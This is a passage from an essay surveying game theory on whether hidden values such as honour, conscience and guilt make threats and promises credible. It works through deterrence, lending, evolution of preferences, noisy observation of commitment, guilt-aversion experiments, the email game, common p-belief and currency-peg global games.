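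If six defenders in ten had honour, an attack would be worth -2 to the challenger, who would attack nobody. Honour would then prevent attacks, but through the challenger's opinion of defenders in general, so a defender without honour would be just as safe as one with it.

In the lending example, by contrast, hidden honesty has no effect if A doubts that borrowers will repay. A refuses to lend, so B has nothing to repay and gets 0 with or without a conscience.

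| | Counterparty doubts the value | Counterparty expects the value |
|---|---|---|
| Defender with honour | -15 | 0 |
| Defender without honour | -10 | 0 |
| Borrower with a conscience | 0 | 10 |
| Borrower without a conscience | 0 | 25 |

These figures include only material gains and losses, not shame or guilt. Someone with a value that supports a threat loses something when the threat fails, while someone with a value that supports a promise loses something when the other side trusts the promise. In both cases, a person with a hidden value ends up materially no better off than someone without it.

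Honour can benefit a defender even if the challenger only sometimes sees it. Suppose the challenger sees whether a defender has honour with probability v, and otherwise knows only that three in ten defenders do. It attacks a defender with honour only when it fails to see the honour, so that defender's expected payoff is -15(1 - v). It always attacks a defender without honour, who gets -10. A defender therefore does better with honour if v is greater than 1/3.

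### Testing the premises

The premise that a commitment benefits the agent through other people's responses does not hold for every commitment. Someone who resolves to stop smoking benefits from keeping the resolution even if nobody knows about it. Retaliation might also prevent a second attack by destroying the challenger's weapons, whatever the challenger believed beforehand. Neither benefit depends on credibility. The premise holds for commitments made to influence others, and the argument depends on it only for those.

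Some counterparties do not act on beliefs about the agent. The crazy driver in the game of chicken dares no matter what, so even a visible commitment would not stop him. Others act from habit. A bird that has been sick after eating one kind of butterfly may avoid that kind afterwards without having what we would call a belief about it. Its behaviour still depends on its experience, so it will eat a poisonous butterfly that looks like a harmless one. Even when counterparties do reason, a change in belief may not change what they do. The challenger still attacks if its estimate of the probability of retaliation rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

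If "hidden" means that nothing the counterparty observes depends on the feature, then a hidden feature leaves the counterparty's beliefs unchanged almost by definition. Real features are seldom hidden this well, because people can reveal them by blushing, through their past behaviour or in what they tell others. Counterparties can also draw conclusions without observing anything. If a defender would benefit from binding itself, a clever challenger might infer that it has secretly done so. Whether such an inference can hold up depends on whether the agent chose to be bound.

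As with the loan, the argument shows only that the challenger has to believe in the defender's honour, not that the honour must be common knowledge.

### Direct and indirect effects

The overconfident firm thinks the price is 15 minus total output, when it is actually 12 minus total output. It earns 18 instead of 16 only because its rival knows about the mistake and makes 3 units instead of 4. If the rival did not know and still made 4, the overconfident firm would make 5.5, the price would fall to 2.5, and the firm would earn 13.75.

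*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) separates the direct effect of such a disposition, which comes through the agent's own actions, from its indirect effect, which comes through the actions of others. If the firm overestimates the 12 by t and the rival does not notice, only the direct effect operates, and the firm loses t²/4. If the rival does notice, both effects operate, and the firm's earnings change by 4t/3 - 2t²/9. With t = 0.3, the firm loses about 0.02 when its mistake is hidden and gains 0.38 when it is visible. The hidden loss is small because a small bias moves the firm only slightly away from its best output, where a slight change in its output hardly affects its profit. This does not hold for changes in the rival's output, so the effect of the rival's reaction need not be negligible.

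Their earlier paper, *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002), proved a general version of this. In almost every smooth game of the kind they studied, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, the player benefits from some degree of distortion if the others can see it. That degree may be negative, so a little spite can help in a game where a little altruism would hurt, and the result does not prove that visible values make people kind.

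They also worked through an example in which players observe each other's preferences imperfectly, and found that dispositions survive there too for almost all parameter values. Similarly, in the market example, a bias can still be profitable when the rival rarely sees it, but only if the bias is slight, and the gain is very small. Suppose the rival can see the firm's mistake in one encounter out of ten, and both firms know when it can. A firm that overestimates by 0.27 then gains about 0.02 on average, while a firm that overestimates by 3 loses about 1.8.

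### Which values spread

Other researchers model how values change over many generations. People act on their values, but those who do well materially leave more descendants or attract more imitators. *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, is a very general treatment. People from one large population meet at random in pairs and play a game. Each sees the other's preferences with probability v, and otherwise knows only how common each kind of preference is. An outcome is stable if a few newcomers, whatever their preferences, can neither earn more than the existing population nor change behaviour much.

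If players can see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, meaning that neither player could earn more by switching alone. Selfish players would settle on an outcome of that kind too, so hidden values don't lead to a new kind of outcome.

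The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 10 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 11 against 0 when only one defects, shows why visibility matters. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. Now add a few newcomers who cooperate when they recognise another newcomer and defect otherwise. They get 1 against the defectors, like everyone else. When two newcomers meet, each recognises the other with probability v, independently, and each can expect

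10v² + 11v(1 - v) + (1 - v)² = 1 + 9v.

This is more than 1 unless v is zero. At v = 0 the newcomers cannot recognise each other, so they can cooperate with one another only by cooperating with everybody, and the defectors exploit them.

Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the analysis to games between distinct groups, such as buyers and sellers. They too give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive level of visibility. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when visibility is nearly perfect, a stable outcome in which nobody randomises must still be efficient. Tu and Juang found that only a weaker form of this result holds for several populations, where it may be possible to improve on a stable outcome for some people without making anyone worse off, but not for everyone at once.

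These results depend on what preferences newcomers can have. A newcomer that recognises another has to cooperate even though the other may not have recognised it, and at low visibility it usually gets 0 for cooperating. A newcomer that is indifferent among all outcomes would be willing to do this, and the models allow for such newcomers, but they may be rare in practice. It is safer to conclude that slight visibility can undermine pure selfishness than that it usually will.

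### Hidden values that survive for other reasons

According to Alger and Weibull's (2019) survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, the literature suggests that evolution favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people with a rare value meet each other more often than they would by chance, that value can spread even though nobody can see it.

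In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a few people always cooperate, and each meets another cooperator with probability s and a defector otherwise. They earn 10s on average, while the defectors, who almost always meet one another, earn about 1. The cooperators do better if s is greater than 1/10. Cooperators might easily meet each other this often among neighbours or relatives if values run in families.

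Alger and Weibull had worked out in *Homo Moralis* (2013) which preferences succeed under such matching. The successful agent puts some weight on its own material payoff and the rest on a Kantian concern, the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. The weight on the Kantian concern equals s, the degree to which agents are matched with their own type. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian payoff is 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and the agent cooperates if the weight on it is above 1/10, whatever it expects the other player to do.

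Hidden cooperation survives here because cooperators more often meet people who would have cooperated anyway. Their hidden value does not act as a commitment, since nobody treats cooperators better for holding it. It would be of no use to a cooperator who moved to a town of defectors.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models people who choose their partners instead of meeting them by chance. They cannot see each other's values, but they see labels and know how common each value is among people with a given label. Even so, one kind of preference prevails. Its holders get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, and among themselves they try to maximise the total payoff. People with a less exclusive preference, who put efficiency first and their own share second, can lose their advantage when values are hidden. They could gain by leaving a bad partner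 for one like themselves, but they cannot be sure who will accept the offer. This is a less clear exception than random meetings between neighbours, because as people sort themselves, the labels come to carry information about their values, and the exclusive cooperators are no longer entirely hidden.

A hidden value can also survive because other players hold mistaken beliefs. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, considers a game in which player 1 can pass or stop, and stopping gives payoffs of (1, 0), with player 1's payoff listed first. If player 1 passes, player 2 can stop, for (0, 2), or pass back. Player 1 then chooses between (3, 1) and a more generous (2, 4). Altruists, who care about the total, always pass. Selfish players who think the others unlikely to pass stop at their first opportunity, so they never learn what passing would have earned them. If players are equally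 likely to take either role and a share *a* of the population is altruistic, altruists earn 3*a* on average and selfish players earn (1 + 2*a*)/2. Altruists therefore do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population. This advantage lasts only while selfish players remain mistaken, because they could earn more if they knew how many altruists there were.

### Secret instructions to a delegate

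If an agent chooses in secret whether to be bound, its counterparties may still be able to work out what it chose. Suppose the owner of one of the two firms can hire a manager who overestimates the market by 3. If the rival sees this, the owner earns 18, as before. If the owner hires in secret, the rival can't safely assume that the manager is overconfident. If it did, and made 3 units, the owner would do better with a correctly informed manager, who would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The rival can work this out too, so the only outputs that neither side has a reason to change are 4 and 4, the same as if the owner ran the firm in person.

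In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Michael Katz identified conditions under which secret contracts of this kind leave the outcome the same as it would be without delegates, and others under which they can change it. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied the same question in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997).

Deterrence can succeed when the defender's instructions to its army are secret, but it can also fail. Suppose the defender can privately order its army to retaliate. In one equilibrium, the challenger expects the order and stays away. The army never has to carry out the order, so the defender loses nothing by giving it and has no reason to withdraw it. In the other, the challenger expects no order and attacks, and the defender is right not to have given one. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, find the same two equilibria when a firm considers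 entering the market of a monopolist that has secretly fixed its plan.

In the peaceful equilibrium, the challenger holds back because of what it expects the defender to do, and the secret order did nothing to create that expectation. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if there is even a small chance that the challenger will attack by mistake, giving the order leaves the defender worse off in expectation, so the defender would rather not give it.

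### Bagwell's example

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that an agent loses the advantage of committing if others observe its choice of commitment with even slight noise.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. Each player chooses S or C, and the leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
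|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays C, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is C, so both get 4. But if the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader should play S, because the follower then replies with S and the leader gets 5.

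Now suppose the follower sees the leader's move correctly 99% of the time and sees the opposite move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has played S, it will treat any sight of C as an error and always reply with S. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader has played C, it will treat any sight of S as an error and always reply with C, and C is then the leader's best move. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Both get 4, as if the follower had seen nothing.

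The noise matters so much because the follower is already certain what the leader chose, so no evidence, however accurate, can change its mind.

A cost of observing an action can have the same effect as noise. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), John Morgan and Felix Várdy showed that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure that the leader has committed will not pay to check, and a leader who expects this has no reason to commit. Similarly, a bank that feels sure all its applicants are honest will not bother to investigate them.

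### Replies to Bagwell

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the players may randomise, his game always has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small.

In the example with 99% accuracy, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A follower who sees S is almost certain that the leader played S, and replies with S. If the follower sees C, either the leader played S and the observation was wrong, or the leader played C and the observation was right. Each case has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, so the follower considers them equally likely. It then gets 2.5 on average from either reply and is willing to randomise. If it replies with S about 49% of the time after seeing C, the leader gets about 4.99 from either move and so keeps nearly all of the benefit of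 commitment.

Turocy's calculations show three equilibria at this level of accuracy. One is close to full commitment, in another both players always play C, and in the third the leader rarely plays S. The first, in which the probability of commitment is high, exists as long as the accuracy is at least 3/4.

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one close to full commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter found this selection principle unusual. In the equilibrium where both always play C, each player would lose by switching, whereas in the random one the leader is indifferent between S and C and so has no reason to use exactly the right probabilities. Most standard selection methods favor the equilibrium where both play C. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) gives a more reassuring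 general result. Equilibria with a little noise come close to at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach without noise, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

Experiments mostly favour Bagwell's critics. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller had people play three versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted, and the results gave some support to the equilibrium close to full commitment. The published paper (2000) covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for his prediction among experienced players.

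In an earlier experiment, *An Experimental Study of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004), Morgan and Várdy made followers pay to see the leader's move. Commitment kept most of its value when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high. Followers looked less often as the cost rose, which equilibrium theory did not predict. Morgan and Várdy's later paper offers a possible explanation. If people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, commitment regains its value. Followers who know that leaders make mistakes have a reason to look, and leaders who expect them to look have a reason to commit.

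### Values that the agent did not choose

Bagwell's leader chooses its move to influence the follower. But most people do not acquire a conscience or a sense of honour to influence others, so his argument should apply less to their values. The challenger is initially uncertain about a defender's honour, so even imperfect evidence can change its mind.

Suppose again that three defenders in ten have honour, and that the challenger receives a sign of a defender's character that is correct 90% of the time. If the sign indicates honour, the probability that the defender has it is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and the challenger stays away. If the sign indicates no honour, the probability is about 0.05 and the challenger attacks. Honour keeps most of its value even though the sign is wrong 10% of the time, because the challenger attacks a defender with honour only when the sign is wrong. That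 defender's expected payoff is -1.5, compared with -9 for a defender without honour.

The evidence must raise the challenger's probability that the defender is honourable above 1/2, so it has to be more reliable when honour is rarer. If three in ten defenders are honourable, the sign must be correct more than 70% of the time. If only one in a thousand is, it must be correct more than 99.9% of the time, because otherwise most signs of honour would come from defenders who lack it.

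Giovanni Maggi made a related reply to Bagwell in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). If the leader has private information that affects what it wants to do, the follower cannot predict the leader's move with certainty and so has a reason to use noisy observations of it. Commitment can then keep some of its value even if nobody randomises.

Uncertainty about the agent is not enough to change what others do if the agent still chooses how to bind itself. Adolph and Wolfstetter showed this with a monopolist that serves a series of markets and faces a new potential entrant in each. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson had found that a small probability that the monopolist is predisposed to fight can keep entrants out of all but the last few markets, because even a monopolist without this predisposition will fight early on to appear to have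 it. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's version, no monopolist is predisposed to fight, but some can choose a binding plan, which entrants observe with a small error or not at all. If random plans are excluded, every entrant enters and the monopolist never fights.

Their proof starts with the last market in which the plan would require a fight. After that market, the monopolist has nothing left to protect by fighting, so without a binding plan it would accommodate the entrant. The entrant therefore expects a fight only from a monopolist that can commit, and the chance of facing one is too small to keep it out. Since the entrant comes in anyway, the fight would bring the monopolist only a loss, and a monopolist choosing its plan in advance would not have included it. The same reasoning then rules out the fight before it, and so on. A monopolist that simply likes fighting doesn't make this calculation,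 which is why its predisposition can deter entrants.

Many values lie somewhere between these cases. Gauthier's constrained maximizer is supposed to adopt its disposition because doing so is profitable. If it could adopt the disposition at will and drop it in secret, it would be in much the same position as Bagwell's leader. A driver who was certain that every sensible hitchhiker had become trustworthy would stop studying their faces, and hitchhikers would then have no reason to become trustworthy. People usually cannot change their characters so easily, which helps others believe them.

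Evolution can also favour a value because of its effect on others, even though it does not plan ahead. In the deterrence example with signs that are 90% accurate, defenders with honour do better than those without it, so honour should spread. Once more than 90% of defenders have it, the challenger will assume that any sign of its absence is probably an error, and will stop attacking altogether. Defenders without honour are then equally safe, so honour has no further advantage and stops spreading. The share at which this happens equals the accuracy of the signs, just as Bagwell's leader commits with probability 0.99 when the follower's observations are 99% accurate. In a population, no defender has to randomise, because a challenger that meets one at random faces the same odds as if each had tossed a weighted coin.

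## How much shared knowledge credibility needs

The lending example shows that a value can make commitments credible without being common knowledge. But A's problem is easy because A acts first and then waits to see what B does. Other counterparties have to act without seeing what someone else has done, and their best choice may depend on what that person thinks of them.

### One counterparty who moves first

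A would lend to B even if B's former landlord had told A about B's conscience and B had no idea that A knew. Similarly, a challenger that expects retaliation leaves a defender alone even if the defender believes others consider it weak.

A needs to believe slightly more than that B has a conscience. A must also think that B understands the arrangement, since a borrower who mistook the loan for a gift would feel no guilt about keeping it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the farmer in Hume's example who would have to help first relies on knowing that her neighbour is rational and knows the payoffs.

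Longer sequences of moves require more levels of nested knowledge. Suppose an investor is considering shares in a small bank whose only likely customer is a builder. She knows that the builder is honest, but if she thinks the bank doubts it, she expects no loan and no profit, so she keeps her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general result of this kind by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (1993). If players move in turn and see each other's moves, each can reason correctly about the rest of the game if she is rational, knows the game and knows what the next player will know. With four moves, the first player needs four levels of nested knowledge, which is a lot but still finite.

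Extra levels of shared knowledge can even make a player harder to predict. Suppose two selfish players take turns in a game that either can end, and reasoning backwards from the last turn leads the first player to end it at once. If it is common knowledge that both are rational and the first player passes anyway, the second has seen something she thought impossible and has no safe basis for predicting his later moves. If she had known less about what he knew, she could have explained his move by his ignorance of her reasoning. Bicchieri and the economists Ken Binmore and Philip Reny raised this objection to the backward reasoning, though many game theorists still accept the standard argument.

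Schelling's remark that it must be known that people know who belongs to the cult concerns a different decision, whether an agent should commit. Suppose the house buyer belongs to the cult and would pay $18,000 after ordinary haggling, leaving him $2,000 better off. If he says "$16,000, cross my heart" and the seller understands, he gains $4,000. If she has never heard of the cult and holds out for more, he has to walk away and gains nothing. He should say the words only if he thinks she is more likely than not to understand them. A seller who does understand has a reason to pretend she doesn't, but pretending stops working once the buyer knows that she understands.

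An agent's value can make its commitment credible to a counterparty who moves first if the counterparty thinks the agent is likely enough to hold that value. An agent that chooses when to commit must also think the counterparty is likely enough to understand.

### Guilt about disappointing someone

A borrower (B) who feels guilty about disappointing people has to estimate what the lender (A) expects. In the earlier model, B repays if θq is greater than 1/2, where θ is the strength of B's guilt and q is B's estimate of the probability that A assigns to repayment. A borrower with θ above 3/4 will repay any loan, and one with θ below 1/2 will keep the money even if A is certain of being repaid. Between these values, B's decision depends on q.

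Suppose θ = 0.6, so that B repays only if q is above 5/6. If A learns θ privately, B may suppose that A knows only that 70% of borrowers repay. B then takes q to be 0.7 and would keep the money. A can foresee this and refuses to lend, despite knowing θ exactly. If B knows that A has learned θ, repayment is possible but not guaranteed. B may treat the loan as a sign of A's confidence, put q close to 1 and repay. But B may instead suppose that A was only just persuaded to lend, put q barely above 2/3 and keep the money.

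Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, tested what happens when both sides know about such feelings. They split 320 people into pairs, each with a truster and a trustee. The truster could end the partnership, giving each of them €1, or continue it, doubling the total to €4. The trustee decided whether to share this equally or take it all.

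After one round, most of the trustees filled in a questionnaire. They imagined having taken the whole €4 and wrote down how much they would give back if the truster had expected them to share with a probability of 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. Trustees who would return more to a truster with higher expectations are averse to guilt. Some people would return less, because trusting someone is kinder when one expects them to take everything. Everyone then played again with a new partner. In 80 of the 160 pairs, the truster had seen the trustee's answers and both knew this. In the other 80, the truster saw no answers.

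The trustees had little reason to lie, because nobody paid them for their answers and they did not know they were about to play the game again. Their answers were much the same whether or not they expected a truster to read them. Guilt was the main motive for more than half the trustees.

Trusters who saw signs that their partner was strongly guilt-averse continued the partnership 50 percentage points more often than trusters who saw little sign of it, and 59 points more often than trusters who had similar partners but no information. The trustees' own behaviour changed less. Strongly guilt-averse trustees shared 23 points more often than similar trustees whose answers stayed private, and 17 points more often than they had in the first round, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. They did expect their partners to be more confident in them. Of the 21 strongly guilt-averse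 trustees who expected their partner to continue and to think sharing at least as likely as not, 19 shared.

These results fit the idea that guilt constrains people who believe that others trust them. They do not show how much each level of knowledge matters, because the disclosure informed the truster and told the trustee that the truster knew. A group in which trusters saw the answers without the trustees knowing would have separated the two effects. On theoretical grounds, for an agent with a moderate amount of this kind of guilt, the counterparty has to believe that the agent holds the value, and the agent has to believe that the counterparty is relying on it.

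### Two conditional cooperators

In the examples so far, one person's value is in question and the other decides whether to rely on it. Now suppose that Ruth and Sam each choose whether to cooperate, without seeing the other's choice. Their material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with Ruth's payoff first in each pair.

| | Sam cooperates | Sam defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
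| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player defects whatever the other player does, but a conditional cooperator cooperates if the other is likely enough to do so too. Suppose conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which raises its payoff for them from 3 to 7. If Ruth is a conditional cooperator and thinks Sam will cooperate with probability x, she expects 7x from cooperating and 5x + (1 - x) = 1 + 4x from defecting, so she cooperates if x is at least 1/3.

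Suppose Ruth and Sam are both conditional cooperators, and each knows this about the other. But Ruth wrongly thinks that Sam takes her for a selfish player, so she expects him to defect and defects herself. If Sam knows that she thinks this, he also defects, and each gets 1, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. If he does not know, he may cooperate and get 0.

Telling Ruth that Sam knows her type removes this obstacle but may leave another a level higher, since Sam may think she still doesn't know that he knows. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, describes a story that philosophers use to argue that no finite number of levels is enough. Two prisoners in separate wings have each found a blueprint showing that every lock opens if someone presses a button in each wing's yard when the bell rings at noon on Sunday. Anyone who presses a button alone faces disaster.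 Showing one prisoner hidden-camera footage of the other studying the blueprint does not make it safe to press, because the other may not know about the footage. Footage of the other prisoner watching footage does not make it safe either. A telephone call between them would make the escape easy.

Ruth and Sam face a much lower threshold than the prisoners, and they may be able to cooperate without knowing each other's type. Suppose it is common knowledge that 40% of people are conditional cooperators, and nobody knows anything more about any individual. If all the conditional cooperators cooperate, each meets a cooperator with probability 0.4, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so none of them has a reason to switch. If only 20% are conditional cooperators, Ruth and Sam each need some evidence about the other in particular, unless they expect to meet repeatedly. With repeated meetings,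 a much smaller share of conditional cooperators can be enough.

They can also avoid the problem by taking turns, with Sam choosing after he sees Ruth's choice. If Sam is a conditional cooperator, he cooperates when she does, because 7 is better than 5, and defects when she does, because 1 is better than 0. Ruth then expects 7t from cooperating, where t is her probability that he is a conditional cooperator, and 1 from defecting. She cooperates if t is above 1/7, whatever he believes about her. A selfish Ruth would get no bonus and expect 3t from cooperating, so even she would cooperate if t were above 1/3.

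Even when it is common knowledge that two players are both conditional cooperators, they may not cooperate if they choose at the same time. If each expects the other to defect, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Their shared values make cooperation possible, but each also needs a reason to expect it from the other, such as an agreement or a precedent. An agreement may help less than expected, because, as Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, a player who intends to defect in games with this payoff structure also wants the other to cooperate, and so would make the same promise as a player who intends to keep it.

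### The email game and common p-belief

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) is the best-known argument that even very many levels can fall short of common knowledge in practice. Its game can be adapted to Ruth and Sam. Both know that Sam is a conditional cooperator, while Ruth is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator or selfish. If she is a conditional cooperator, her computer automatically sends a message saying so. Sam's computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

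Suppose for the moment that the bonus is 2.5 instead of 4, so that each cooperates only if the other's cooperation has a probability of at least 2/3. The argument then runs as follows:

- If Sam has received nothing, Ruth is almost certainly selfish, so he defects.
- If Ruth's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. She therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that Sam has received nothing and will defect. His cooperation is less likely than 2/3, so she defects.
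- If Sam has received one message and sent one reply, the same calculation tells him that Ruth has probably not received the reply. In that case she will defect, so he defects.

Each step leads to the next, so neither of them ever cooperates, however many confirmations they exchange. Rubinstein found this paradoxical because hardly anyone who had seen a long run of confirmations would behave this way.

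The argument depends on the threshold being above 1/2. With the original bonus of 4, Ruth needs only a 1/3 probability that Sam will cooperate. When her first message goes unanswered, she still thinks there is almost an even chance that it arrived. If Sam cooperates whenever he receives it, she should also cooperate, which makes cooperating the right choice for him as well. One delivered message is then enough for them to coordinate. In Rubinstein's own game, a failed attempt at coordination loses more than a successful one gains, which also puts the threshold above 1/2.

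Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave a general account of such cases in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet showed that players who are very likely to have common p-belief about their payoffs, with p close to 1, can behave almost as they would under common knowledge.

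For Ruth and Sam, p only needs to be 1/3. If it is common 1/3-belief that both are conditional cooperators, there is an equilibrium in which they both cooperate. Without this common belief, they cannot both cooperate in equilibrium, because each cooperates only if they think it at least 1/3 likely that the other is cooperating too. Selfish players never cooperate, so each must also think it at least 1/3 likely that both are conditional cooperators, that both of them think so, and so on. The population with 40% conditional cooperators meets this condition even though nobody knows anyone else's type.

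Credible commitment between two conditional cooperators therefore requires common 1/3-belief rather than common knowledge. The required probability is 1/(b - 1) for a bonus of b, so it falls as the value becomes stronger, from 2/3 for a bonus of 2.5 to 1/10 for a bonus of 11. If the bonus is less than 2, no amount of shared knowledge helps, because defecting is better even against someone who is certain to cooperate.

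### Knowing values and knowing plans

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger asked the related question of what players have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. It is enough that each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. This takes only one level of knowledge, so players don't also have to know what the others know.

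Usually people can only assign probabilities to one another's choices. Aumann and Brandenburger called these probabilities conjectures. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that both are rational, and knows the other's conjecture. With three or more, Aumann and Brandenburger also assumed that the players started from the same probabilities and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Otherwise two players might assign different probabilities to a third player's choices.

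Ruth and Sam knew each other's types when they failed to cooperate, but Ruth was wrong about what Sam expected her to do. If she had known that he expected her to cooperate, and he had known that she expected the same of him, they would have had all the knowledge they needed to cooperate. Knowing each other's plans can therefore make up for knowing little about who knows whose values. But this may reduce the need for shared knowledge less than it seems to, because Ben Polak showed in 1999 that if the payoffs are common knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply that the players' rationality is also common knowledge.

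Common knowledge of values cannot replace knowledge of plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a game of chicken in which each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. Staying on course is better for a player who thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to swerve. Even if it is common knowledge that both players are rational and have these payoffs, both may think this, in which case they will crash.

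### A currency peg

Whether a government can keep its promise to hold its currency at a fixed value depends on what many speculators believe about one another. Suppose the government will defend this peg unless more than a share R of speculators attack, so that R measures its resolve. Attacking costs a speculator 4 and brings in 10 if the peg falls, so a speculator attacks if the probability of the peg falling is above 0.4.

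Even if it is common knowledge that R = 0.7, the peg may hold or fall. It holds if nobody attacks, and a speculator who attacked alone would lose 4. It falls if everybody attacks, and a speculator who stayed out would miss a gain of 6. So although everyone knows the government's resolve, its promise is only as credible as the speculators expect one another to find it.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998) that a little private uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. Their speculators were uncertain about the state of the economy, but the argument also works for resolve. Suppose each speculator has a reading of R that may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, and attacks if that reading is below some cut-off. A speculator whose reading is exactly at the cut-off has no idea how it ranks among everyone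 else's, so for her the share of others who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The peg falls if that share is above R, which has probability 1 - R. She is indifferent when 10(1 - R) = 4, or R = 0.6. Governments with more resolve than this keep the peg, and those with less lose it.

A government with a resolve of 0.7 is therefore safer if speculators are slightly unsure of its resolve than if its resolve is common knowledge. Under the same uncertainty, a government with a resolve of 0.5 will lose the peg, although it might have kept it under common knowledge.

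The speculators' information is very good, but it is far from common knowledge. A speculator with a reading of 0.70 knows that R is at least 0.69. Someone else's reading may be as low as 0.68, so she knows only that the others know R is at least 0.67. At the next level, she knows only that they know that everyone knows R is at least 0.65. Each further level lowers the bound by another 0.02. At the 36th level, she can no longer rule out a government that would give up without being attacked.

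Game theorists call models of this kind global games, after work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993). The unique outcome depends on private information being precise enough relative to public information. If everyone reads the same accurate newspaper report about the government's resolve, both outcomes can become possible again. People may be less sensitive to this difference than the theory implies. In laboratory tests of such games in 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels found only small differences in behaviour between public and private information.

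When an agent makes a commitment to many counterparties, each must believe in the agent's resolve and expect enough of the others to stay out. That expectation doesn't require the resolve to be common knowledge.

### People who will act only if they are certain

Common knowledge is sometimes essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people will join a revolt only if they can be sure that enough others will. Four people each require three participants, counting themselves. In one arrangement they form a square, and each knows the requirements of her two neighbours but not of the person opposite. Each therefore knows that three people are willing to join a revolt of three. But each also has to consider that the person opposite might never join. In that case neither of her neighbours would join, because they don't know each other's requirements and couldn't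 be sure of having three participants. She can't count on her neighbours, so she stays at home, and the others do the same.

If three of the four instead know one another's requirements directly, and each knows that the others do, those three revolt. Their willingness is common knowledge among them, even without a public announcement, and the fourth person does not need to know of it. Other groups can then join while knowing less. For example, a group whose members each need five participants can join once it knows that the three will act.

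Chwe's rebels need common knowledge because they will not take any risk. If they were willing to revolt with a 90% chance of having enough participants, a high enough degree of common belief would do.

### Doubts that anyone has common knowledge

Some philosophers, including Harvey Lederman in his dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, doubt that people ever have common knowledge of anything that matters. Lederman discusses two generals who will win if both attack at dawn and lose if only one does. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. On the usual analysis they never attack, because every message, even a confirmation, needs to be confirmed. Lederman finds this absurd, and imagines the generals explaining to their king that they did not feel ready because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. He argues that real generals would attack, and that psychological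 explanations simpler than common knowledge can account for it.

Lederman also argues that common knowledge is impossible. As Nagel explains his argument, people can judge something like an object's height only to within a certain range. They have to widen that range to work out what someone else knows about the height, and widen it again to work out what that person knows about their own knowledge, much as the speculators did with the government's resolve. After enough levels, the range is so wide that it rules nothing out. Lederman extends the argument beyond measurable quantities, concluding that at very high levels people do not even know that they are dealing with others who are capable of knowledge. Timothy Williamson had already argued that each added level of knowledge is harder to reach than the one below it.

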